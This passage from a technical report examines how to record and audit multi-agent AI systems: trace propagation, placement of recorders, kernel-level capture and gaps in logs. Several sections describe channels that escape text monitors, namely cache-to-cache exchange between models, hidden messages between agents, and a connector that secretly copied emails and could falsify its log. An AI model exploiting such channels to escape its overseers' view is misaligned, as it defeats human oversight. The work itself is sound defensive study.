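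In those 25 cases, a log of the requests would have been accurate word for word but still misleading, because the model worked from more than the logged request. A careful reader would see the abandoned messages earlier in the log and could suspect that they were still affecting the model. To test this, the auditor could send the logged request to a fresh copy of the same model. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same request, a different decision would be a reason to look at the cache.

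This fault can occur only if the server keeps a session open between requests. Shah and Kathrotia expect it to be rarer on servers that reuse stored results only for exactly matching text. A company that rents a model often can't see the provider's cache. In that case, they suggest that the company at least record that the cache's state was unknown.

They also built a program that writes a record whenever information moves between the conversation, the memory, the files and the server. They tested it on 240 runs, half of which had a deliberate fault such as a lost constraint, a reused approval or an uncleared cache.

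| Record | Faulty runs detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 120 sound runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 28 | 42 |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records | 118 | 0 |

The high score is partly due to the test's design, because the same two people chose the faults and decided what the records should contain. The test also has little bearing on a complete model log, because the first record in the table contained no model inputs, and Shah and Kathrotia describe standard traces as holding mainly times, roles and call identifiers. A patient reader who had the full text of every request would probably have found many of the lost constraints, but the uncleared caches would have been much harder to find.

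### Messages that are not text

Two language models can also exchange the contents of their key-value caches without writing any text. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model reads a question and passes its cache to a small trained network. The network converts the cache into a form a second model can use and combines it with that model's own cache. The second model then writes the answer.

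In one test with two small models, the first model wrote an average of 80 tokens per question when it communicated in text, and none when it passed its cache to the second. Passing the cache also cut the time per question from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues report that, across their tests, accuracy was about 3 to 5% higher with the cache than with text.

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, uses a simpler method that needs no training. It takes a weighted average of the two caches, where K and V are the stored keys and values:

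(K, V)_fused = θ (K, V)_sharer + (1 − θ) (K, V)_receiver

With θ at 0, the receiving model works only from its own cache, and with θ at 1 it works only from the other model's. Khare passed the cache of an eight-billion-parameter model to a four-billion-parameter one. At θ = 0.5, the smaller model answered 86.6% of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, compared with 78.0% alone and 83.8% with a written hint from the larger model. From the smaller model to the larger, the written hint worked better, with 87.8% against 86.0% for the best mixture. The gain in speed was more consistent, and the first token of the answer arrived up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

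The logs of both models would show that each received the question and that one of them answered, but not what the first model contributed. *AgentSight* and similar tools, which read the text passing to and from a model, would miss it too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) says of the problem for oversight that "there is no text to read, encoded or otherwise".

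An auditor who reads the log carefully might notice a model that takes in questions and never writes anything. The auditor could even reproduce the exchange, because in these two systems the cache follows from the text the first model read and from its fixed parameters. That would require both models, the conversion network or the value of θ, and software that repeats the calculation closely enough. The result would be a very large table of numbers, and the auditor could test whether the answer changes without it but couldn't read it as a message. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company with access to the models can record such states as they pass and link each one to the action that followed.

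The published work is still experimental. Fu and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, Khare tested models of up to eight billion, and both used multiple-choice questions. Fu and colleagues' method needs a separately trained network for each pair of models, so the number of networks grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Khare argues that this limits the method's use in production. Khare's method works only when the two caches have the same shape, and even then some pairs gained little.

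Other research has similar limits. *KVComm* (2025) shares the cache from selected layers of a model to reduce the amount of data. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a hidden channel for one task at a time, and its first attempts to reuse a channel on different tasks brought no detectable benefit. Khare distinguishes all such work from reusing caches between identical copies of one model, which avoids processing the same text twice.

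None of this rules out that commercial systems exchange caches, and a provider could do so without its customers noticing. A company that runs its own models can check how they are connected, but a customer of a service sees only the question it sent and the answer it received. The customer would have to ask the provider whether the models behind the service communicate in any way other than text.

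## How many hops have to be watched?

The number of places where a company needs to record to close these gaps depends on how its modules connect. The number of connections can grow much faster than the number of modules.

### Stars, full networks and trees

A link is a route that messages can take, shown as a line in the message graph. A hop is one use of a link. The office assistant's seven hops use seven different links, but if the assistant searched twice, the link to the search module would carry two hops. A company has to choose which links to record before it knows which hops will occur.

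In a star with n modules around the language model, the model log covers all n links. Each new module adds one link, which the log also covers.

At the other extreme, every module can call every other. The two directions count separately here, because a search module that calls a mail module is doing something different from a mail module that calls a search module. If there are n modules, the model included, each can call n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) directed links. The model can call n − 1 modules and n − 1 modules can call it, so the model log covers a share of

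2(n − 1) / n(n − 1) = 2/n

With ten modules, that is 18 of 90 directed links, or 20%. With twenty, it is 38 of 380, or 10%.

When modules call other modules, the hops form a tree. If the model calls b modules, each of those calls b more, and so on for d levels, there are b + b² + … + b^d hops. The model log covers only the first b. If b and d are both 3, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 hops, and the log covers 3 of them, or about 8%. A fourth level would add 81 hops, none of them in the log.

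If the three modules that the top model calls are all subagents, and the company logs their models too, coverage rises to 12 of 39 hops, or 31%. If the nine modules on the next level are also subagents, logging their models as well covers all 39. But if those nine are ordinary programs, the last 27 hops have no language model at either end, so model logs can't cover them.

Such hops are common in systems that search documents. Chang, Zhou and colleagues measured ten agent applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). One of them researches a question and writes a report. It converts the documents it finds into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and stores them in a searchable database. A single request moved roughly 5,000 vectors, totaling more than 20 megabytes. A log of the language models' inputs and outputs would contain the passages the application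 later gave them, but not this traffic.

Sometimes one log covers several agents. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five applications with three to five agents each, and all the agents in a run used the same model server. A log kept at that server would include every agent's model calls. But the agents sent messages to each other over a separate protocol, so the log would include a message only if the receiving agent's program copied it into a prompt.

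### The fewest places to record

A company needs to record each link at only one end, since either end has the call and the reply. The modules it records must therefore include at least one end of every link. Mathematicians call such a set a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is the minimum vertex cover problem. In a message graph with modules M and linked pairs E, a set C of modules is a vertex cover if, for every pair {u, v} in E, u or v belongs to C.

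Watching two modules is enough to cover all seven hops in the office assistant. The search module takes part in three of them and the mail module in the other four. Watching one module can't be enough, because the hop between the search module and its index shares no endpoint with the hop between the mail module and the file store.

This smallest set doesn't include the language model, even though it's usually the easiest module to log. Records from the search and mail modules would contain all seven hops, including the two in the model log. But they would lack the employee's request, which isn't counted among the hops, and the orchestrating program's instructions to the model. An auditor needs both to learn why the assistant mailed a particular contract, so the company has good reason to keep the model log as a third record.

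| Layout | Links | Covered by the top model's log | Fewest modules that cover every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with ten modules | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten modules that can all call each other | 90 (directed) | 18 | 9 |
| Tree with b = 3 and d = 3 | 39 | 3 | 10 |
| Office assistant | 7 | 2 | 2 |

A fully connected system needs n − 1 recording points because any two modules that keep no record leave the link between them unrecorded. In the tree, the nine modules on the second level take part in 36 of the 39 hops, and the top model covers the remaining three.

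Finding the minimum is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every large graph. This matters little for small systems, because a computer can try every possible set. The largest application in Zhang and colleagues' test has five agents and nine tools, and these fourteen modules give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sets to check. Twenty modules give about a million, which a computer can still check quickly.

If the graph is a tree, the smallest set of modules to record at is easy to find at any size. A company can pick a module with only one link, record at the module on the other end, cross out every link this covers, and repeat. For the office assistant, this gives the search and mail modules in two steps. For a large graph with many loops, the company can pick any uncovered link, record at both ends, and repeat until every link is covered. This never uses more than twice the minimum number of modules.

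Drawing the graph correctly is often harder than working out from it which hops to watch. A model with a tool that runs commands can start almost any program on the computer, so nobody can list all the links in advance. Kernel-level capture works without that list, because programs have to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection.

### When a module can't be trusted

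A vertex cover works only if the chosen modules record their own hops accurately. The developer of postmark-mcp, the connector that secretly copied emails, could have made it omit the extra recipient from its log. If a company can't trust a module's log, it has to record that module's hops at their other ends, which for postmark-mcp included the mail server.

On the graph, this means the untrusted module can't be a recording point, so every module linked to it has to be one. If the company doesn't trust the office assistant's mail module, it needs records from the language model, the file store, the filter and the mail server. With the search module, that makes five recording points instead of two. The model log is now essential because it's the only trusted record of the requests sent to the mail module.

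If two untrusted modules are linked to each other, the company can't rely on either one to record the traffic between them. It has to put something it trusts between them, such as a gateway, or capture the traffic in the operating system.

Recording both ends can be worthwhile even when the company trusts every module. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing tool that makes one entry when an agent sends a message and another when the recipient gets it. Both entries can carry the message's identifier and a hash of its content. If either entry is missing or the hashes differ, an auditor knows something went wrong with the message or its record. If the company records only one end, a lost entry may leave no sign.

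### How small gaps add up

Suppose the recorders capture each hop with probability p, and losing one hop doesn't affect the chance of losing another. A trace of k hops is then complete with probability p^k. If p is 0.99 and the trace has 40 hops,

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

so a third of such traces lack at least one hop. For 99% of them to be complete, p would have to be about 0.99975, or one lost hop in 4,000. Recording both ends helps a great deal if the two recorders fail independently. With each at 99%, both miss the same hop only once in 10,000 times, and 99.6% of 40-hop traces have a record of every hop.

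How much this matters depends on what the auditor has to show. An auditor looking for one particular email has a 99% chance of finding its entry, however long the trace is, but one who has to show that the assistant sent nothing else needs the whole trace, which will be incomplete a third of the time.

Real gaps are often correlated. If a recorder stops completely for 1% of the time, it also loses about 1% of hops, but around 99% of short traces are complete and most of the others are missing entirely. For most audits this is better than scattered losses, though for a few it is much worse. An outage is easier to notice, because every trace stops at once.

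Gaps in the record can also cluster in the longest conversations. AgentLoupe, the tool that Bao and colleagues built to label the files an agent writes, keeps at most about 128 kilobytes of each piece of traffic it intercepts and marks any that it cuts short. The record still includes the hop but is missing some of its content. Requests to a model usually repeat the conversation so far, so once one request exceeds a limit like this, later ones probably will too.

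Failed calls may have worse records than successful ones. *Ready Cohorts* (Chen, 2026) examined public traces of agents tested on airline, retail and telecoms tasks, with 9,031 model calls in 851 sessions. In 52 entries, or 0.6%, the recorded end time was no later than the start time. If these errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 50 of the 851 sessions. But 52 entries also recorded a failed call, and Chen doesn't say whether they are the same 52. If they are, the timing was wrong for exactly the calls that failed, which an auditor would probably check first.

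Overload is another likely cause. *Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), describes "message storms", in which agents exchange so many messages that the system runs short of resources. It also describes agents that keep delegating work to subagents until they reach a limit or run out of time. A recorder on the overloaded machine would be most likely to drop entries at these times, when there are the most hops to record.

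### What real systems produce

Published figures from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how long traces are, but they use different units. A tool call is a hop from the language model to another module. A model call is one request to the model and its reply, which may contain several tool calls or none. A span can represent a hop or something larger. In *A^2E* (2026), which describes an engine for auditing agents, the top span represents a whole run, and the spans inside it represent smaller activities such as model calls and tool calls.

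In Seyedghorban and colleagues' smallest example, the counts of these units differ widely. A planning agent calls its model once and sends a plan to a coding agent, which also calls its model once. There is only one hop between the agents, but the description implies nine spans: one for the run, two for its phases, two for the agents' steps, two for the model calls, and two for sending and receiving the plan.

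The best public figures on tool calls come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) also has a figure for coding sessions. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.42 million tasks on a commercial platform for general-purpose agents, and *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of 13 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The means below for Liu and colleagues and for Chang and colleagues come from dividing their totals.

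| Source | What it counts | Typical number | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls per user request | 2 (median), 10.8 (mean) | 113 (99th percentile) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls per session | 25 (median), 101.4 (mean) | 1,438 (99th percentile) |
| *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* | Tool calls per coding session | 10 (median) | – |
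| Chang and colleagues | Tool calls per test request | 25.5 (mean) | – |
| Zheng, Jiang and colleagues | Model calls per task | 2 (median) | 39 if a user started it, 16 if software did (99th percentile) |
| Liu and colleagues | Model calls per session | 55 to 60 (mean) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Spans per run | 64 (one representative run) | A few hundred |

If a recorder captures each hop 99% of the time, it will have a complete record of a request with two tool calls 98% of the time. This falls to 74% at 30 calls, the 90th percentile in Zhu and colleagues' data, and to 32% at 113 calls. So a recorder that seems reliable on most requests can leave incomplete records of most of the longest ones.

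Those long runs also contain a large share of the model calls. On the platform that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied, the median session had two model calls, but the largest 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of all calls. If every model call is equally likely to cause a complaint, an auditor will trace more than half of all complaints to these sessions.

The model also affects the number of hops. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents manage changing workloads, reports a median of 72 steps per trial for Claude Opus 5 and 320 for a GLM model. On one workload of 30 tasks, the Claude model delegated to subagents 20 times, while a DeepSeek model never did. A company that replaces its model therefore needs to measure its traces again.

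Subagents are still fairly rare. The median trial in *AOS-Bench* started none, and calls to subagents made up 1.7% of tool calls on Zheng, Jiang and colleagues' platform. In 82% of sessions there, the model calls formed a chain with no branches. These systems look much more like a model that calls one tool after another than like the tree with 39 hops.

Some model calls come from the program that orchestrates an agent, rather than from the user or the main agent. Chang and colleagues examined a day of records from a coding agent in commercial use, covering 35,037 sessions. The orchestrating program called a model 3,170 times to shorten conversations and 2,684 times for other tasks, such as checking whether an action was safe or whether the agent was stuck in a loop. That is only about one call for every six sessions, but an auditor may especially want to see the safety checks. If the program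 sends these calls to a separate model, the main model's log won't contain them.

The tool-call figures mostly describe hops that a model log already covers. They don't count the hops between ordinary programs that result from each call. There could be many of these, because 52.2% of tool calls on Zheng, Jiang and colleagues' platform were commands, and each command can start many programs.

Operating-system records give a rough idea of this activity. AgentLoupe's log of the scheduled job averages 33 entries per exchange with the model. Zheng and colleagues counted 3,153 events in the test with six coding agents, even after AgentSight had merged related ones. Neither figure is a count of hops, because starting a program, opening a file and making a connection can all be separate events within one hop, and a program that reads its own settings file hasn't called another module.

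For agents that mostly run commands, such as coding agents, the best place for a second recorder is therefore usually the computer where the commands run. Logging the subagents' models as well would add little in a typical session but could add a lot in the few sessions with heavy delegation. The office assistant runs no commands, so its company would do better to start with the mail module, which takes part in four of the seven hops and has the most lasting side effects.

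## How are records from different modules joined?

Suppose the office assistant's company now keeps logs at the language model, the search module and the mail module. Together the logs contain all seven hops, but in three separate lists. To join them into a trace, an auditor has to know which call caused which.

Joining records becomes difficult when requests overlap. Say two employees ask the assistant, a second apart, to mail the same contract to two different accountants. The mail module's log lists two fetches of the file, two checks by the filter and two messages to the mail server. Somebody replaced the file between the two fetches, so one accountant received the old version. The log doesn't show which accountant did, because the request that fetched its file first may have sent its message second. Comparing times from different machines may not help either. If the mail server's clock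 is a few seconds slow, its log may show the email arriving before the employee asked for it.

### Passing an identifier with each call

The most direct solution is to attach an identifier to every call. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that sets technical rules for the web, defines a common format for it. The format is a line of 55 characters called a traceparent, for example:

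`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two characters are the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same for everything one request causes. The next 16 identify the span that made the call. The last two hold settings. The standard defines only one setting, which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the call.

When the employee's request arrives, the orchestrating program picks a trace identifier and opens the first span. It sends the trace identifier and its span identifier with each call it makes. The receiving module opens its own span, records the caller's span as the parent, and puts its own span identifier in any calls it makes to other modules. W3C requires tracing software that receives a traceparent to send one with its outgoing requests. A relay that records nothing can forward the traceparent unchanged.

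For the office assistant, this produces one span for the whole request and one for each hop. The table leaves out the requests to the language model itself.

| Span | Operation | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrating program handles the employee's request | None |
| 2 | Search module answers the query | 1 |
| 3 | Index returns fifty candidates | 2 |
| 4 | Re-ranking model sorts them | 2 |
| 5 | Mail module handles the call to send | 1 |
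| 6 | File store returns the contract | 5 |
| 7 | Filter checks the message | 5 |
| 8 | Mail server accepts the message | 5 |

An auditor who starts from the mail server's entry can follow the parent links from 8 to 5 to 1 to reach the employee's request, even if the modules' clocks disagree. If two employees mail the same contract, their requests have different trace identifiers, so the auditor can match each fetch with the message it belongs to.

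Suppose a relay in front of the mail module discards the traceparent. The mail module receives a call with no identifier and starts a new trace. Spans 5 to 8 are still joined to one another, but span 5 no longer has a parent. The auditor finds two separate traces. The first shows an employee asking for a contract to be mailed and the assistant only searching for it. The second shows the mail module sending a contract, with no record of a request.

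If the mail module instead received the identifier but failed to pass it on, spans 6, 7 and 8 would each start a new trace, leaving four pieces. In general, a trace in which every span has at most one parent is a tree, so losing k links splits it into k + 1 pieces.

For example, the controller in kagent, software for running agents, dropped the traceparent when it relayed requests to an agent. In February 2026 a developer, syn-zhu (2026), proposed a fix that let requests bypass the controller and also made the controller pass the traceparent on.

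Tracing software may also discard spans on purpose. Engineers looking for slow modules often need only a sample of requests, and W3C gives the example of keeping one trace in a hundred. It warns that traces fragment when each component makes its own choice. If the software behind each of the eight spans above independently kept one request in ten, all eight would keep the same request only once in 100 million requests. A single decision at the start, passed along in the traceparent's last two characters, would give a complete trace for one request in ten. Even then, an auditor looking into one particular email would probably find no trace of it. A company that wants traces for audits therefore has to turn sampling off for the actions that matter.

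The model log also fills a gap in a complete trace. Spans 2 and 5 both have span 1 as their parent, so the trace shows that the assistant searched and then mailed something, but not that the model chose the contract from the search results. The model log shows this because it includes the search results the model received before it wrote the mail call. The company can join the two records by storing the tool call's identifier in both. Seyedghorban and colleagues include this identifier among the fields of their tool-call spans.

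### Common names for what a span contains

Records from different makers' modules can share a trace identifier but use different names for the same information. OpenTelemetry, an open standard with software libraries for producing and collecting spans, also publishes a common set of field names for spans, including fields for the model's name and the number of tokens it used.

OpenTelemetry's names for generative AI are still provisional. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from a company that sells a gateway. In May, Greptime (2026), another vendor, reported that the project had published no timetable for a stable version.

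An auditor can miss records when a field is renamed. In version 1.37, OpenTelemetry replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for one name won't find records that use only the other. Some software also follows older conventions, such as OpenInference. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a group that works on networks for agents, recommends converting those fields to OpenTelemetry's names.

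Spans can still be joined, because joining depends on the traceparent, a W3C standard since 2020, but the unfinished names make them harder to search and compare. A more serious limit for an audit is that OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and replies optional, since they often contain personal or business data. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore have a complete tree of calls but none of the text that passed between the modules.

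### Crossing from one program to another

A web request can carry the traceparent in a header, separate from the message. Some tools run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages without web requests, so there is no such header. The Model Context Protocol carries the traceparent inside the message, in the `_meta` field.

Several libraries were already passing trace context in Model Context Protocol messages when Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, proposed adding the practice to the protocol's specification. The proposal was meant to keep libraries from choosing different names for the same field. If one library wrote `traceparent` and another looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the trace would break even though both supported tracing. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), released in July, fixes the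 names. Its maintainers expect that a trace can now run from the user's program through the tool server to whatever that server calls next.

The specification defines how to send the identifiers but doesn't require anyone to send them, and libraries differ in how much they handle. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, says that the protocol's Python library passes them automatically from version 2, while version 1 needs a server-side patch. The Ruby library delivers the identifiers unchanged, but Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* leaves developers to connect them to tracing software.

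The July version also removed session identifiers, which an auditor could have used to group calls. Previously, a server could give each client an identifier, which the client sent back with every request. Now, a server that needs to keep information between calls can return a handle, such as the number of a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends handles because the model can see them and use them across several tools. Because the model sees the handle, it also appears in the model log, where an auditor can use it to link the calls that share it.

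Repeated requests are another reason to pass a trace identifier. If the connection breaks while a tool is answering, the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to send the request again under a new request identifier. An auditor counting request identifiers would then find two calls when the model wrote only one. If both requests carry the same trace and parent identifiers, the auditor can recognise the second as a repeat but can't tell whether the tool acted twice.

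Practice varies more when one agent calls another. A2A (Agent-to-Agent) is a protocol for agents that run as separate services. *Tracing Remote Agents*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent framework, puts the traceparent in the HTTP header, while Splunk, which sells monitoring software, puts it in the A2A message's metadata. If one agent writes it only to the header and the other looks only in the metadata, they lose the link between their records.

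Google's *A2A Extensions* describes another arrangement, in which the called agent returns a list of its steps with its answer. The caller can nest that list inside its own trace, and if the called agent used a third agent, that agent's steps can be nested one level deeper. This is useful when the agents belong to different companies and the caller can't access the other company's logs, but the caller receives only what the other agent's software reports.

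Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tracing tool that records sending and receiving a message as separate spans. The tool can put the trace identifiers into the message and restore them when the other agent receives it, so the recipient's work continues in the same trace. The tool also records the two agents and the channel they used in both spans.

A company could also use the tool to drop messages, either before they are sent or when they arrive, and check whether its traces reveal the loss. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only delays, so their results don't show how well this works.

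### Recording inside the agent's software

Spans exist only if some code creates them. A developer can write that code by hand for each module or use a package that adds it automatically.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a package of the second kind for agents written in Python. When an agent starts, the package replaces each of the agent's public methods (the named pieces of code that other code can run) with a wrapper. The wrapper records the method's name and a summary of its arguments, runs the original method, and then records how long it took and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper records the error.

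AgentTrace also records the prompts sent to the model, the model's replies and any reasoning it writes out. To record interactions with external systems, it uses OpenTelemetry to patch common Python libraries for web requests and databases. A database query then produces a span without extra code from the agent's developer. All these records carry a trace identifier and a span identifier.

If the office assistant's orchestrating program were written in Python, AgentTrace could record its calls to the search and mail modules. It would not record the other five hops, which happen in other programs. To record those, the company would have to install a similar tool in the search and mail modules and make sure the identifiers were passed between them. Likewise, when a coding agent runs a build command, AgentTrace records only the method that started the command.

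AgentTrace stores summaries of arguments and results, so an address or a file name could be missing. If recording fails, the agent keeps running, so it can act without leaving a record. The fields that AlSayyad and colleagues list for every record don't include a parent identifier, so an auditor can use the local log files to group the events of a run but may not be able to tell which event caused which. To trace causes, the auditor would need the copy that AgentTrace exports as OpenTelemetry spans.

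AgentTrace can even alter the messages it records before the agent's program receives them. If a model's reply contains a marked passage of reasoning, the wrapper moves that passage to the log and returns only the answer. Most programs probably don't need the passage. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the package as lightweight but report no measurements of its speed or of how many actions it captures.

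### Linking system events to a model's reply

Recording system events in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can capture what the agent's own software leaves out. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both record these events as they happen using eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the kernel.

Both tools also need the text of the model's replies, which usually travels over an encrypted connection. They attach to the functions that encrypt outgoing text and decrypt incoming text, and copy the unencrypted text there. If the agent uses a different encryption library, someone first has to find the right functions in it.

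This gives two streams, one of model replies and one of system events. Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to join them using three kinds of evidence.

AgentSight uses process descent to join records, relying on the kernel's record of which running program, or process, started which. If the agent starts a command shell and the shell starts a compiler, AgentSight puts all three in one tree. It ignores events from processes outside that tree, which removes most of the computer's unrelated activity.

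**Closeness in time.** AgentSight looks for actions that follow a model's reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

**Matching arguments.** If the model's reply contains a file name, a web address or a command, AgentSight searches for the same text in the system events that follow.

The evidence that a reply led to an action is strong when the requested action, the timing and the process all match. If a reply contains an instruction to delete `draft.txt`, and a process that the agent started deletes the file 200 milliseconds later, an auditor has little reason to doubt that the reply led to the deletion.

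Descent shows that the agent was responsible for an action, but not which of the model's replies led to it. Suppose an agent has two subagents in the same process, and their models reply within half a second of each other with an instruction to run the project's tests. The agent starts the tests twice. Both test runs have the same parent, fall within the time window of both replies, and match the same command. If only one of the runs deletes a file, AgentSight cannot reliably determine which subagent's reply caused the deletion.

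Zheng and colleagues claim that these signals establish causes definitively, but they describe the first stage as heuristic linking. They tested AgentSight on three cases and didn't report how often it made a wrong link or missed a right one. The links are therefore best treated as well-supported guesses, with much stronger support for a single agent than for several agents working in parallel.

### Labels that outlast the agent

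AgentSight can't follow an effect that another program triggers an hour later. Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe to avoid this by attaching a numbered label to the things an agent touches. The label moves as follows:

1. When an agent sends a new, independent prompt to a model, the kernel gives the part of the agent that sent it a new label.
2. If a labelled process starts another process, the new one inherits the label.
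3. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file receives the label.
4. Any process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
5. A labelled process also passes its label to a connection it uses, and a process that receives data through that connection can take it from there.

Every recorded event includes a label, so AgentLoupe can group events without guessing from their times. It used these labels to link the scheduled job to the exchange that had created it.

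The main risk is that labels spread too widely, which researchers call dependency explosion. Suppose the agent, acting on prompt 12, adds one line to a settings file that many programs read when they start. Each of those programs gets label 12, and so do the files they write. When a backup program later reads these files, its archive gets the label too. An auditor who searches for what prompt 12 caused would get most of the computer's activity, even though the added line affected almost none of it.

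AgentLoupe limits how labels spread. A new prompt starts a new label instead of adding to the old one, and AgentLoupe stores a cross-reference between the two. An older label can't replace a newer one. A label from one session can't take over a process in another, but AgentLoupe records these refused transfers. Users can also make labels expire after a set time or exclude particular programs and files.

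These rules help most with agents, because agents keep sending new prompts. A backup program never sends one, so somebody has to exclude it or let its label expire. But if labels expire after a week, AgentLoupe will lose the link to a job that runs once a month.

AgentLoupe can also miss real links. Its rules don't cover memory that two programs share directly. The labels are stored in one computer's kernel, so a file copied to another machine arrives without its label, and a restart would probably erase the labels unless AgentLoupe saved a copy. A file also appears to hold only one label at a time. If prompt 12 put a wrong bank account number in a spreadsheet and prompt 15 then corrected a spelling mistake in it, a program that opened the spreadsheet afterwards would get label 15. The auditor would have to search the earlier entries to find prompt 12.

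Bao and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. This requires test runs in which the true causes are known in advance. Until somebody does this, an auditor can use a label to decide where to look, but still has to open the file and check whether its contents could have had the effect.

### Using only the times of messages

Sometimes a company has no identifiers and can't change the modules or record activity on the computers that run them. It may still have a list of messages with the sender, recipient and time of each. In 2003, Marcos Aguilera and colleagues studied what can be learned from such a list in distributed systems, treating the modules as black boxes.

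One method matches records by looking for calls that fit inside other calls. Suppose the search module receives a query at 0 milliseconds and replies at 400. It calls the index from 20 to 120 and the re-ranking model from 130 to 390. Both calls fall within the time the search module spent on the query, so the query probably caused them.

If a second query runs from 10 to 410 milliseconds and its own call to the index runs from 30 to 130, each index call fits inside both queries, so the times allow two ways of matching calls to queries. With five queries that overlap like this, there can be 5! = 120 ways.

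How often this happens depends on how busy the module is. If queries arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and each lasts T seconds, the chance that a given query overlaps no other is

e^(−2λT)

The factor of 2 is there because another query overlaps the given one if it starts up to T seconds before or after it. With T at 0.4 seconds and six queries a minute (λ = 0.1 per second), 92% of queries have no overlap. At two queries a second, only 20% have none.

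Aguilera and colleagues wanted to find the modules that made a system slow, so some wrong matches didn't matter much. Another of their methods compares the overall flow of messages into and out of a module to find recurring delays. With data from thousands of searches, it could show that the search module usually calls the re-ranking model about 10 milliseconds after the index replies. That average would be little help to an auditor who wants to know which employee's search failed.

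Delays may also be less regular in systems built on language models. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message between two agents by a second. This lengthened the whole run by an average of 1.3 seconds in a simple two-agent workflow, and by an average of 59 seconds (median 6.6) in ChatDev, a larger system in which agents write software together. Part of the difference may be unrelated to the delay, because a language model can do the same task differently each time. But if the same task can take a minute more or less, it is hard to say how soon an effect should follow its cause.

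Timing works better for repairing a trace that has broken in one place. If the office assistant's trace breaks at the mail module, the auditor can look for a mail trace that starts a few milliseconds after the model's call and has the same address and file name. Usually only one will match. The auditor should mark that link as inferred so later readers don't mistake it for one the software recorded.

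The office assistant's company controls its modules and runs no commands, so the best way for it to join records would be to pass identifiers between modules, with timing as a fallback. A company with coding agents would also need kernel-level capture, because it can't ensure that every program started by a command passes the identifier on.

| Method | What it needs | What it sees | What it misses |
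|---|---|---|---|
| Passed identifiers | Every module on the path must pass them on | Which call caused which, even on different computers | The link to anything after a module that drops them |
| Instrumentation in the agent's software (AgentTrace) | Access to the agent's Python program | The agent's methods, its model calls and its use of patched libraries | What other programs do, including those the agent starts |
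| Kernel-level capture with descent, time and arguments (AgentSight) | Control of the agent's computer and a known encryption library | Programs, files and connections that descend from the agent | Effects that unrelated programs trigger later, and work on other computers |
| Kernel-level capture with labels (AgentLoupe) | The same, with rules to stop labels spreading | Delayed effects that pass through files or connections as well | Shared memory and other computers; it may also add false links |
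| Timing alone | The times of all messages, from clocks that agree closely | Typical paths, and single paths when requests don't overlap | Which of several overlapping requests caused a call |

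## What does it cost to cover every hop?

Recording every hop slows the system down and takes up storage. Somebody also has to read the records, and engineers have to build and maintain the recorders without exposing the personal data they collect. Delay and storage are the easiest of these burdens to measure and, for most systems, the smallest.

### Slower operation

Zheng and colleagues built the kernel-level recorder AgentSight, and Bao and colleagues built another, AgentLoupe. Both teams timed the coding agent Claude Code on three similar tasks, with and without their recorder. Zheng's team ran each task three times, and Bao's team ran each one five times. Bao's team also timed AgentSight on their own machine.

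| Task | AgentSight (its developers' timing) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues' timing) | AgentLoupe (its developers' timing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising a project | 3.4% slower | 4.5% slower | 4.5% slower |
| Writing code | 4.9% slower | 2.5% slower | 8.0% slower |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% slower | 1.7% slower | 7.7% slower |

Three or five runs are too few to reliably measure differences of a few percent, because an agent may take a different number of steps each time. Compiling the project took 22.97 seconds with AgentLoupe's labelling off and 23.00 seconds with no recorder. A recorder can't speed up a compiler, so that difference is noise. With labelling on, compiling took 24.78 seconds, which suggests that most of the time AgentLoupe adds comes from passing labels between programs and files.

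Developers who time their own tools also have an interest in reporting low overhead. The makers of a competing tool have at least measured AgentSight too, and the average overhead across the three tasks was 2.9% in both measurements.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-Warden* that another kernel-level recorder causes delays of 0.2 to 3.5% and increases the processor time spent in the operating system by 0.6 to 3.7%. Its overhead may be lower partly because it tracks programs and ordinary files but doesn't read the model's messages.

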